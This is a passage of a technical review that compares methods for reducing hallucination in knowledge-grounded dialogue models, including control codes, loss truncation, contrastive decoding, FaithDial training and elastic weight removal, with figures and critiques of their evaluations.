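Resampling alone worked less well than control codes. The paper suggests that ten draws were sometimes too few to find a passing reply, particularly from a model trained without tags. For some conversations, ordinary T5 presumably almost never writes a passing reply.

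The scores in the first two columns are biased toward the controlled versions because the same program wrote the tags and checks the finished replies. A model could therefore score well by learning the program's mistakes. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to the human ratings, for which three people judged each of 100 replies per version.

Resampling adds to the problem because it selects whatever passes the checks, including replies the classifier wrongly accepts. This may be why adding resampling to control codes raised predicted entailment from 89.0% to 94.0% but lowered the human faithfulness rating from 4.64 to 4.42. The drop is only just statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

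The human ratings still show a large improvement in faithfulness. Fluency stayed at 5.00 with control codes, and relevance fell by a small but statistically significant 0.18. However, dodecaDialogue, an earlier chatbot trained on many dialogue tasks, got 4.37 for faithfulness without these controls, so better general training can apparently achieve much of the same gain.

The checks agree with human ratings to some extent. Across all the rated replies, the faithfulness rating had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of words from the knowledge and 0.68 with predicted entailment. Neither check had any real correlation with relevance. These figures pool very different systems, one of which averaged only 2.48 for faithfulness, and the correlations would probably be lower among replies that had all been steered towards passing the checks.

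A simpler approach did about as well on the automatic checks. The researchers threw out every training reply that failed any of the three checks, which left about 12,000, or one in six. When T5 was trained on those alone, 91.9% of its replies were labelled as entailed, slightly more than with control codes on the full data. Nobody rated this version by hand, so it's unclear whether training on the other five sixths helped T5. Control codes do let whoever runs the system switch to a chattier style by changing the tags.

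Their most visible failure is copying. In one conversation, a speaker says that they have no sense of balance and find even a bike hard to ride. The controlled GPT-2 is given the knowledge that people have also used unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking, and it only repeats this. Replies like this are why 42% of CTRL's output was rated uncooperative in the audit.

The tags don't guarantee that the knowledge supports a reply either. One speaker asks which countries have *Dancing with the Stars*, and the knowledge names only the British series behind the format. T5 with control codes replies, "british, uk, england, and japan." Another speaker asks whether George Foreman invented the grill that carries his name. According to the knowledge, Michael Boehm created the concept, but the controlled GPT-2 answers, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Most of that reply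 comes from the knowledge, but "yes" is the wrong answer.

### Skipping the replies that are hard to predict

Loss truncation needs no check against the knowledge, because it assumes that invented content is hard to predict and skips the examples with the highest loss. Kang and Hashimoto implement it in three steps:

1. They train on all the data for a while. Early losses say little about which examples are bad, and even a bad example can teach a model to write fluently.
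2. They keep the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cut-off that separates the highest fraction, $c$, from the rest.
3. They carry on training but set the loss to zero for any example above the cut-off, so that it no longer affects the model.

Their argument for the method includes a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ be a distance between the model's outputs and human ones. It is 0 if even a perfect classifier couldn't tell them apart and 1 if such a classifier never made a mistake. Then

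$$D^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2,$$

where the KL term measures how badly the model's probabilities, $\hat p$, fit the data that is left after dropping the fraction $c$. If $c$ is small, a model that fits the remaining data well must be close to human writing. But in the experiment on news headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6. The last two terms then add up to 1.56, and since $D^2$ can't exceed 1 anyway, the guarantee is empty at that setting. It becomes empty once $c$ passes about 0.41.

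The case for loss truncation therefore rests on experiments. Its good factuality rating for headlines came from combining it with a second step, which samples many headlines and picks one at random from the 10% with the highest probability under the model. The researchers didn't report a factuality rating for loss truncation alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement it caused. The second step also removed most of the variety. On a measure of diversity, ordinary sampling scored 0.98, loss truncation alone scored 0.88, and loss truncation with the second step scored 0.12.

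*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that loss truncation is not very effective at removing invented names from summaries when unsupported sentences don't have a higher loss than supported ones. The paper proposes applying the loss cut-off to single tokens instead of whole examples, and also cleaning the data.

Loss truncation assumes that the examples a model finds hard to predict are the flawed ones. Conversations are likely to break this assumption often, because personal chat is easier to predict than a supported reply full of dates and foreign names. The method could therefore keep the chat and drop the supported reply. Even so, it cut T5's hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia by about 13 points, a useful reduction for a method that needs no labels.

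### Comparing predictions with and without the knowledge

Some remedies change only how a trained model picks its words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed *context-aware decoding* in *Trusting Your Evidence*. This method runs the model twice at each step, once with the knowledge and once without it. Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

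Write $z_K(w)$ for the logit of token $w$ with the knowledge and $z_0(w)$ for its logit without. The method chooses the next token from

$$p(w)=\operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+a)\,z_K(w)-a\,z_0(w)\big].$$

The expression in brackets equals $z_K(w)+a\,[z_K(w)-z_0(w)]$, which adds the shift caused by the knowledge again, multiplied by $a$. Setting $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose that there are only two possible tokens, that A is the one the knowledge supports, and that $a=1$.

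| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| With the knowledge | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Contrast | 2 × 2.0 − 0.0 = 4.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 | 0.88 |

The knowledge raises the probability of A from 0.05 to 0.38, but ordinary decoding would still usually choose B. The contrast raises the probability of A to 0.88, or to 0.68 with $a=0.5$.

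In the paper's example, LLaMA, a language model from Meta, is asked how many World Cups Argentina has won. It receives a text that lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two", which was right when its training data ended.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on questions with a supporting document. In NQ-Swap, the correct answer in each document has been replaced with a random name, and an answer counts as correct only if it is the replacement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with $a=1$.

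| Model | Decoding | Original documents | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | Ordinary | 23.8 | 9.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | Context-aware | 34.0 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Ordinary | 85.5 | 73.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Context-aware | 82.5 | 77.1 |

LLaMA often did not use the document, and the contrast helped it a great deal. FLAN-T5, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, mostly used the document already, so it gained little on the altered documents and lost a little on the original ones. The paper attributes the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the same questions. Most generators trained on Wizard of Wikipedia also already use the sentence they receive, so the gains would probably be smaller in conversation.

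NQ-Swap also shows what happens when the knowledge is wrong, since a perfect score would mean repeating a false answer every time. If a chatbot's search returns the wrong birth year, the chatbot is more likely to repeat it under this method than under ordinary decoding. Control codes have the same weakness, because a wrong year copied from the knowledge passes all three checks.

### The contrast in conversation

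Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, adapted the idea to dialogue. Their method, PMI-Decode, gives the model the dialogue history in both runs and removes only the knowledge from the second. The score of the next token is

$$\log p(w \mid K, H, w_{<t}) - \alpha \log p(w \mid H, w_{<t}),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the system always takes the highest-scoring token, this is the same rule as context-aware decoding with $\alpha=a/(1+a)$, so $a=1$ corresponds to $\alpha=0.5$.

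As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so rare words can score highest. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million becomes a thousand times more likely. One that rises from 0.3 to 0.9 becomes only three times more likely, although it is obviously the better choice. At $\alpha=1$, a model trained on FaithDial wrote strings of names that weren't English sentences.

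To prevent this, PMI-Decode chooses only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities, given the knowledge, add up to a chosen threshold. With $\alpha=0.5$ and no threshold, a grammar checker found errors in 54.8% of replies. With a threshold of 0.6, it found errors in 11.8%, still more than the 6.9% it found with the same threshold but without the contrast.

Nandwani and colleagues trained BART separately on three datasets and compared beam search with and without the contrast. In one of the datasets, MultiDoc2Dial, an agent answers users' questions from documents. BLEU here measures overlap with the human reply.

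| Dataset | Q², ordinary | Q², contrast | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | 0.63 | 0.65 | 30.6 | 29.0 |
| TopicalChat | 0.68 | 0.73 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| FaithDial | 0.83 | 0.87 | 13.5 | 12.4 |

The gains in Q² are modest, as expected from generators that already use the knowledge they are given. They are also a little suspect, because the contrast favours words from the document and Q² tends to score copied replies higher. The researchers therefore asked people to judge 50 replies from each of MultiDoc2Dial and TopicalChat, and report a 15% improvement in faithfulness on both. Relevance rose slightly on MultiDoc2Dial and fell slightly on TopicalChat, and grammar was slightly worse on both. With so few replies, even the improvement in faithfulness could be due to chance.

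There is separate evidence that the contrast reflects whether the knowledge supports a reply. Nandwani and colleagues applied it to finished replies from BEGIN, comparing the probability of the whole reply with and without the knowledge. The resulting score identified fully attributable replies with an F1 of 0.697, compared with 0.610 for Q². However, they defined a faithful reply as one that the document and the history together entail, which is a looser definition than the FaithDial paper's.

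PMI-Decode is most useful when ordinary decoding would give a stock answer, as in one example from MultiDoc2Dial. A user's car insurance lapsed while they were on active military duty, and the document explains what to do. Ordinary decoding produces "Unfortunately, no relevant information is found", which occurs about 1,800 times in the training data. This reply is nearly as likely without the document as with it, so PMI-Decode lowers its score and gives the procedure instead.

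Lowering the score of stock phrases is a problem when a stock phrase is the right reply. The researchers found that their method can't answer "Hello!" or "Good-bye" properly, because no document makes a greeting more likely. The method would probably also penalize a reply admitting that the knowledge doesn't contain the answer, although they don't test that. Running the model twice can also halve the number of replies a system produces in a given time.

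### When the contrast overturns a correct answer

Even irrelevant knowledge can affect the output of context-aware decoding, because in practice almost any text shifts the model's predictions a little, and the contrast enlarges the shift. The contrast would have no effect if the knowledge left the predictions unchanged, since the two sets of logits would then be the same.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) studied cases where a model answered correctly without a passage, then changed its answer after receiving one that should have made no difference. In one case, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. Llama 3.1 or a similar model answers "Michael Gambon" from memory, and the passage confirms it. With the passage, ordinary decoding still gives Gambon, but context-aware decoding gives Richard Harris, the first actor, whom the passage mentions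 but doesn't name.

For example, suppose Gambon has a logit of 5 with or without the passage, while Harris rises from 1 to 4 because the passage mentions an earlier actor. Ordinary decoding would favour Gambon, 5 to 4. With $a=1$, Gambon gets $2\times5-5=5$ and Harris gets $2\times4-1=7$. The method penalises Gambon because the model already scored it highly without the passage, and so favours Harris, which is both false and unfaithful to the passage.

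Two successors from 2025, AdaCAD and CoCoA, vary the strength of the contrast at each step. AdaCAD strengthens it when the two predictions differ more, and CoCoA also uses the model's confidence. With either method, the model still answers "Richard Harris".

Tao and Agrawal add a gate that can switch the contrast off. Let $D$ be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. Let $m_0$ and $m_K$ be the gaps in probability between the top two tokens without and with the passage. The system uses

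$$z(w)=\begin{cases} z_0(w) & \text{if } D\le 0.3 \text{ and } m_0 \ge 0.3,\\ z_K(w) & \text{otherwise, if } m_K \ge 0.05,\\ \text{a contrast of the two} & \text{in all remaining cases.}\end{cases}$$

On 900 test questions, adding the gate raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 27.6 points over context-aware decoding, 13.8 over AdaCAD and 32.4 over CoCoA. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same model and the same pool of questions. On a wider set of benchmarks, the gains were 16.7, 10.9 and 5.7 points, respectively.

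The gated system used the contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and a version without it did almost as well. Tao and Agrawal conclude that the important decision is whether to follow the passage or the model's memory, and that blending the two is rarely necessary. These results weaken the case for the contrast as a general remedy, at least for question answering with recent models.

The gate helps less with misleading passages than its headline gains suggest. On 100 sampled questions paired with passages that suggested a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% correctly without the passages and 29% with them. The gate raised the 29% to only 31%.

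It also has a different goal from faithfulness. In one example, the question is when the United States normalised relations with China. The passage mentions only an announcement in 1978, but the gated system gives the correct date, 1 January 1979, even though the prompt told the model to use only the references. By the definition of faithfulness, this answer is a hallucination, although it is true and most users would be glad to have it.

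Other work also tries to apply the contrast selectively. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses a model's attention patterns to predict whether a passage conflicts with the model's memory, and adjusts the contrast to the severity of the conflict. *Accept or Repair* (2026) lets the model answer normally first, keeps the answer if the passage supports it, and otherwise repairs it with contrastive decoding. That should leave the correct answer unchanged in the Dumbledore case.

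*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises earlier contrastive methods for always favouring the passage, and argues that the usual tests hide this problem. NQ-Swap rewards a model for following the passage, and NQ-Synth uses passages that agree with the model's own answer, so neither shows whether a method can recognise a passage it should not follow.

### Context-Fidelity Boosting

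Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, describe a method that subtracts nothing. It raises the logits of tokens that appear in the knowledge, an idea borrowed from watermarking, where a slight preference for certain words makes generated text detectable. There are three versions:

- Static boosting adds the same amount, $\delta$, to every token that occurs in the knowledge.
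- Context-aware boosting adds more when the knowledge has a larger effect on the model's predictions. The amount is $\delta_{\min}+(\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min})D$, where $D$ is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured once before the reply begins.
- Token-aware boosting shares that amount out unevenly. A token gets more if the model is paying more attention to it in the knowledge at that moment, or if it is closer in meaning to the rest of the knowledge.

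The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. FactKB is an automatic score for the factual consistency of summaries, and CNN-DM and XSum are collections of news articles. The last two columns are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | FactKB, CNN-DM | FactKB, XSum | NQ-Synth | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 48.4 | 86.5 |
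| Static boosting | 95.2 | 66.3 | 73.1 | 34.9 |
| Context-aware boosting | 97.2 | 66.9 | 73.1 | 34.9 |
| Token-aware boosting | 94.3 | 55.3 | 73.4 | 32.4 |

Boosting does well on summaries and on questions where the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. When the two conflict, it does far worse than AdaCAD, because raising the right answer's score by a fixed amount may not be enough when the model scores a wrong answer much higher. It also does worse than context-aware decoding on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

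Three annotators rated token-aware boosting at 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for context-aware decoding. That is hard to reconcile with the table, since half of the 200 examples came from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD was right more than twice as often as token-aware boosting. Higher ratings on the summaries may have offset this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the two halves separately.

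Static boosting, the simplest version, is also the fastest. It took 1.38 seconds per CNN-DM summary, compared with 2.00 for context-aware boosting and 10.39 for token-aware boosting. By the paper's estimate, even the token-aware version adds less than 0.01% to the number of calculations at each step, but that figure is a poor guide to running time, since this version took seven and a half times as long as static boosting. *Grounded Decoding* (2026), which proposes a rival to contrastive methods, found that two of them, context-aware decoding and AdaCAD, slowed a system down without making its answers substantially more accurate.

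Methods that change logits need access to them, which developers who use a model through a company's interface often don't have. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run their gate on GPT-5.2 for this reason. Such developers can still use resampling, because it needs only the finished replies.

The evidence for most of these successors comes from summaries and question answering. An exception is CoDe, which *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) tested on Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial. Zhang and colleagues did not test on conversations, where boosting could do badly. It makes the word "reliant" more likely whether the reply says that pandas are reliant on conservation or on vulnerable species, and it doesn't help a paraphrase such as "inaugurated" for "opened". A model that uses it might well repeat the sentence about mountain biking to a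 speaker who has just said they have no sense of balance.

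## Does training on corrected conversations make replies faithful?

Training on corrected conversations makes replies much more faithful, but many are still unfaithful. The main evidence comes from FaithDial, the edited version of Wizard of Wikipedia. Human raters found that training T5 on FaithDial instead of the original conversations cut its hallucination rate from 55.8% to 23.2%. An automatic critic that Dziri and colleagues built from the same data gave a rate of only 4.3% for the FaithDial-trained model. Later papers also report automatic rates close to zero, so it matters whether such measures can be trusted.

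### Correcting the conversations

Dziri and colleagues edited existing conversations because correcting a reply takes less time than writing one from scratch. Editing also yields two versions of the same turn, one hallucinated and one faithful, which a model can learn to tell apart. They kept only conversations that included a knowledge sentence and that the apprentice had started. Their budget covered 44% of the training conversations and all the validation and test conversations.

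Ten crowdworkers did the editing, after a qualification test and several trial rounds. A linguistics student checked about ten of each worker's tasks a day and rejected poor work. For each wizard reply, the worker first chose one of the categories from the earlier audit, and the category determined the edit:

- If the reply was wholly or partly hallucinated, the worker removed the unsupported content and put in something from the knowledge.
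- If the reply was generic, such as "That's nice", the worker added content from the knowledge.
- If the reply was uncooperative, the worker made it respond to the other speaker while keeping it faithful.

Automatic checks discouraged workers from copying the knowledge. When the knowledge didn't contain an answer, the wizard had to admit that it didn't know and offer what the knowledge did contain. In one edited reply, the wizard has no rap artists to recommend but explains that rap's precursor is griot, from West Africa. A linguist who read 45 of the conversations found that 48% included something the wizard couldn't answer from the knowledge. Factual questions about the topic prompted half of the admissions of ignorance, personal questions 30% and opinions 20%.

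The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's messages, because a message that answered the old reply often made no sense after the new one. In the surfing conversation, the speaker originally asked where the wizard liked to surf. In the new reply, the wizard says it can't surf, so the speaker asks about waves outside the ocean instead. The finished dataset has 5,649 conversations and 50,761 messages.

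Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies, and by majority vote 94.4% were faithful. In the project's audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, only 20.9% of the original replies were faithful. The workers presumably applied FaithDial's exemptions, such as the one for the wizard's remarks about being a bot, but no plausible difference in rules would explain a gap that large.

The faithful replies in FaithDial are also more conversational than those in the original data, which mostly just stated facts. In FaithDial, 36.2% of the faithful replies express an opinion that the knowledge supports, 35.5% ask a follow-up question and 18.3% acknowledge the previous message.

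### The critic

The editors' labels also provided training data for a critic. Dziri and colleagues used about 14,000 original wizard replies labeled "hallucination" as unfaithful examples. For faithful examples, they combined the edited replies with the originals that were already faithful, about 20,000 in total. They trained RoBERTa on all 34,000 examples and compared it with versions trained on other datasets. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

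| Training data | BEGIN | The critic's own test data |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE, contradictions within conversations | 58.8 | 38.5 |
| DNLI, pairs from conversations between people with personas | 59.8 | 30.9 |
| MNLI, general pairs of sentences | 61.1 | 81.6 |
| The 34,000 replies from FaithDial's editors | 71.6 | 86.5 |

None of the classifiers had trained on BEGIN, so the first column is a fair comparison between them. The FaithDial critic scored 10.5 points higher there than the classifier trained on MNLI, a general entailment dataset. On FaithDial's own test data, the critic's lead was only about 5 points, so training on general entailment is enough to get much of the critic's performance there.

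But 71.6% isn't a strong result in absolute terms. A program that called every reply in the final version of BEGIN unfaithful would be right 70% to 77% of the time, depending on how one counts generic replies. If the 71.6% is plain accuracy on that version, the critic did about as well as this program would. The paper's abstract calls what appear to be the same results F1 scores, so the comparison may not be exact.

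### Learning from bad replies as well as good ones

Ordinary training shows a generator only the reply it should imitate. The contrastive objective, InfoNCE, also shows it replies to avoid. One vector represents the dialogue history and the knowledge, and another represents each candidate reply. The dot product of the two is a score for how well the reply matches its context. Let $s_+$ be the faithful reply's score and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ the scores of the unfaithful ones, of which there are at most eight. The objective adds this loss to the ordinary one:

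$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_k}}.$$

If the faithful reply scores 2 and each of eight unfaithful replies scores 1, the fraction is $e^2/(e^2+8e)$, or about 0.25, and the loss is 1.37. If training raises the faithful reply's score to 4 and lowers the others to 0, the fraction rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. The model can reduce this loss only by representing faithful and unfaithful replies differently.

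Some of the unfaithful replies are original wizard replies that the editors had labelled as hallucinated. To produce the rest, Dziri and colleagues replaced verbs or named entities in the knowledge sentence, much as they had for BEGIN's adversarial set. They then gave the altered sentence and the dialogue history to a generator trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. The unfaithful replies therefore include personal chat as well as replies that closely resemble the knowledge but get a detail wrong. The method also needs a faithful reply for every context, so they could use it with FaithDial but not with the original conversations.

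### What training on FaithDial did to T5

Every version of T5 in the next table replied to FaithDial's test conversations. The critic judged all the replies, and three people judged each reply in a sample of 200 per version. The raters scored faithful replies from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, engagingness, and restating the knowledge in a new way.

| Training data and method | Hallucinated, critic (%) | Hallucinated, raters (%) | Cooperative | Restates | Engaging |
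|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 46.5 | 55.8 | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| WoW, control codes | 45.2 | 44.2 | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| WoW, loss truncation | 41.4 | 42.5 | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial | 4.3 | 23.2 | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| WoW, then FaithDial | 2.0 | 20.9 | 3.59 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| FaithDial, control codes | 5.7 | 20.8 | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial, loss truncation | 4.0 | 24.2 | 3.59 | 2.42 | 2.03 |
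| FaithDial, InfoNCE | 1.4 | 19.9 | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

Better data helped more than any method did. Every version trained on FaithDial hallucinated far less than every version trained only on the original conversations, although by the paper's count FaithDial is a third of the size. The replies were also more cooperative and engaging. When a speaker asked whether the system had considered being a paramedic, the InfoNCE version replied that it was a bot and couldn't be one, then described what paramedics do.

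The differences among the FaithDial versions are much less certain. InfoNCE lowered the hallucination rate found by raters from 23.2% to 19.9%, a drop of less than one standard error with 200 replies per version. The paper marks even the gap between 20.8% and 19.9% as statistically significant, which is hard to believe because the gap is fewer than two replies. The best evidence for InfoNCE is that it scored highest on all three quality scales, whereas control codes reached nearly the same hallucination rate with much less cooperative replies. The quality scores also need some caution, because they include an average of 0.92, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

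Dziri and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which may have caused some of the remaining hallucination, since beam search did better for T5 in a later test by Wan and colleagues.

### Why the critic and the raters disagree

Switching T5 from the original conversations to FaithDial removed 91% of the hallucination according to the critic, but only 58% according to the raters. Their estimates differed by at most about 9 points for versions trained on the original conversations, and by 15 to 20 points for every version trained on FaithDial.

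The likely reason is that the critic and these generators learned from the same edited replies. All of the critic's hallucinated examples are original replies, and by the paper's figures roughly four in five of its faithful examples are edited ones. A critic can do well on such data partly by recognising the editors' style, such as remarks about being a bot and facts introduced by "did you know". A generator trained on FaithDial learns the same style, so the critic may label its reply faithful even when a detail is wrong. The errors left after training may also be harder to spot, and the paper's results can't separate the two explanations.

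T5's score on Q² rose only from 75.2 to 79.5 when it was trained on FaithDial instead of the original conversations. This was the version of Q² that uses an entailment model to compare answers. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² handles partial hallucinations badly. It also discards questions about the speaker, so it misses many of the invented experiences that FaithDial's editors removed and probably understates the improvement.

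A T5 model trained on corrected conversations still hallucinates in about one in five replies, according to raters. Their figures are the most reliable because the raters compared the replies with the knowledge and agreed very closely on hallucination (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91).

### Questions the knowledge can't answer

Dziri and colleagues also collected 200 test questions whose answers weren't in the knowledge. Three people judged whether each reply handled the question appropriately. The InfoNCE version trained on FaithDial did so 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the loss-truncation version trained on the original conversations.

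The two versions differ in both data and method, so the test doesn't show how much of the 50-point gap is due to the corrections. The corrections probably account for most of it, because FaithDial contains many examples of a wizard admitting ignorance and then saying something useful. Loss truncation can only skip replies, so it can't teach a kind of reply that the training data rarely contains.

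### Transfer to other datasets

A model trained on FaithDial might have learned only to handle one-sentence Wikipedia knowledge. To check, Dziri and colleagues tested the model on other datasets and compared it with a T5 trained on each dataset's own conversations. Again, three people judged 200 replies from each model.

| Test data | Training data | Hallucinated, critic (%) | Hallucinated, raters (%) | Cooperative | Engaging |
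|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0 | 71.4 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 59.3 | 41.0 | 3.07 | 2.20 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5 | 68.4 | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 21.8 | 48.4 | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| WoW | WoW | 57.9 | 48.0 | 2.96 | 1.39 |
| WoW | FaithDial | 7.7 | 24.2 | 3.54 | 2.78 |

The lower hallucination rate carries over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, the raters found a hallucination rate 30 points lower for a model that had never seen a TopicalChat conversation than for one trained on them. But over 40% of its replies on TopicalChat and CMU-DoG were still hallucinated, about twice the rate on FaithDial's test set. The critic measured a larger improvement than the raters did on all three datasets. The difference was greatest on CMU-DoG, where the hallucination rate fell by 74 points according to the critic and 20 according to the raters.

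Replies on TopicalChat and CMU-DoG also became less cooperative. In one TopicalChat conversation, a speaker wonders why the University of Iowa's locker room for visiting football teams is pink. The model trained on TopicalChat invents an answer, saying the visitors are probably scared of it. The model trained on FaithDial says it doesn't know, then brings up the highest score in a football game, from 1916. This reply is faithful and honest, but it drops the topic the speaker raised.

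### Subtracting a model that hallucinates

Labelled hallucinations can also help without a corrected reply for each one. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, train a model to hallucinate and then subtract what it learned from an ordinary generator. The method has four steps:

1. They train Flan-T5 on all the conversations in the usual way. Call its weights $\theta_0$.
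2. They train a copy further on hallucinated replies only. For Wizard of Wikipedia, these are the replies that FaithDial's editors had labelled. For other datasets, they pair each reply with knowledge from a random conversation, which works surprisingly well.
3. They subtract the first set of weights from the second. The difference, $\tau$, records what training on hallucination changed.
4. They remove that difference from the ordinary generator, adjusting the amount for each weight.

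The simplest version of step 4, task arithmetic, uses one number for every weight, $\theta'=\theta_0-\lambda\tau$. Elastic weight removal instead estimates how much each weight matters. The estimate, $f$, comes from the Fisher information and is the average squared gradient:

$$f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\mathcal D}\big(\nabla_\theta \log p(u\mid K,H)\big)^2.$$

A weight has a large $f$ if a small change to it would noticeably change the model's predictions on the data $\mathcal D$. Let $f_0$ be a weight's importance for ordinary conversation and $f_1$ its importance for hallucinating. The new value is

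$$\theta'=\frac{\lambda_0 f_0\,\theta_0-\lambda_1 f_1\,\tau}{\lambda_0 f_0+\lambda_1 f_1}.$$

With $w=\lambda_1 f_1/(\lambda_0 f_0+\lambda_1 f_1)$, the formula becomes $\theta'=(1-w)\theta_0-w\tau$. A weight that matters mainly for ordinary conversation has a $w$ near 0 and barely changes.

As printed, the formula shrinks the original weight as well as subtracting the change from training on hallucination. Suppose a weight is 0.50, training on hallucination raises it to 0.56, and $w=0.05$. The new value is $0.95\times0.50-0.05\times0.06=0.472$. Of the 0.028 drop, 0.025 comes from shrinking the original weight and only 0.003 from subtracting the change. A comparison with task arithmetic therefore tests the use of importance and the shrinking together.

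Three graduate students rated replies from the smaller Flan-T5. They judged whether the knowledge supported everything in each reply and whether the reply paraphrased the knowledge or mostly copied it, and they scored how cooperative it was from 1 to 3. The table gives the results on Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Method | Hallucinated, critic (%) | Not fully supported, raters (%) | Paraphrased, raters (%) | Cooperative |
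|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.3 | 27.7 | 19 | 1.74 |
| Control codes | 10.3 | 14.5 | 12 | 1.58 |
| Control codes and task arithmetic | 8.9 | 11.2 | 16 | 1.58 |
| Control codes and elastic weight removal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 8 | 1.50 |
| Quark | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5 | 1.51 |

Quark, a competing method from 2022, repeatedly samples replies during training, scores them and teaches the model which scores they got. Control codes combined with elastic weight removal produced the fewest unsupported replies, and the paper reports a statistically significant lead over the next best method. The combination also did best on DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations with answers from FAQ pages. There it reduced unsupported replies from 10.3% to 2.0%, while Quark's rate, 14.0%, was higher than with ordinary training. Unlike contrastive decoding, elastic weight removal needs no extra computing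 resources when the chatbot is in use, because it produces a single model of the original size.

The gain in faithfulness came with more copying. The share of paraphrased replies fell from 19% to 8%, and cooperativeness fell too. Daheim and colleagues tried to counter this by adding the weight changes of a second model trained on replies that shared many words with the knowledge but copied no long stretches. Without control codes, this combination raised paraphrasing to 25%, but 24.9% of its replies were not fully supported, which isn't significantly better than ordinary training. On DSTC9, it reduced both unsupported replies and paraphrasing.

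These ratings also suggest that the FaithDial critic is reliable for generators trained on the original wizards' replies. All the generators in the table were trained this way, and in every row the critic's score is within about 4 points of the raters'. When Daheim and colleagues trained Flan-T5 on FaithDial instead, the critic flagged hallucination in just 0.3% of replies. Elastic weight removal lowered that to 0.1%, but Q² stayed at 66.4. With so few replies flagged to begin with, the critic's score could hardly show whether the method helped.

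### Preference pairs

Newer work often trains on pairs of good and bad replies with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *Enhancing RAG with Active Learning on Conversation Records* (2025) applies it to records of conversations with assistants that retrieve documents. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

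Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio $p/p_0$ for the preferred reply grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected reply. InfoNCE makes a similar comparison between vectors, whereas DPO acts directly on the probabilities of the replies.

*TrueBrief* (2026) uses DPO to train small models to summarise faithfully. Each preferred text is free of hallucination and is paired with up to three rejected texts that contain synthetic hallucinations. FaithDial similarly creates unfaithful replies on purpose. Its pairs of original and corrected replies could also be used for DPO, but good results on summaries don't guarantee good results on conversations.

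### A claim of zero hallucination

Another approach trains the model to cite its sources. Pandya (2026) makes the boldest claim for it in the title of *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue: Reducing Hallucination to Zero in English-Hindi LLMs*.

The training data consists of 135,000 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial, DSTC9 and machine translations of all three into Hindi. Each prompt contains numbered passages, and the target reply cites them by number. The models first learn to translate between English and Hindi, then to write English replies with citations, and then to write them in both languages. The final stage uses reinforcement learning.

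Pandya tested six models on 7,500 held-out examples using only automatic measures. The hallucination rate is the share of replies with unsupported claims, as judged by an entailment model. FactScore in this paper is an entailment model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how consistent the replies are with the facts. The last column is the percentage of citations that disappear when the cited passage is removed from the prompt.

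| Model | Hallucinated before training (%) | Hallucinated after (%) | FactScore after | Citations that disappear, after (%) |
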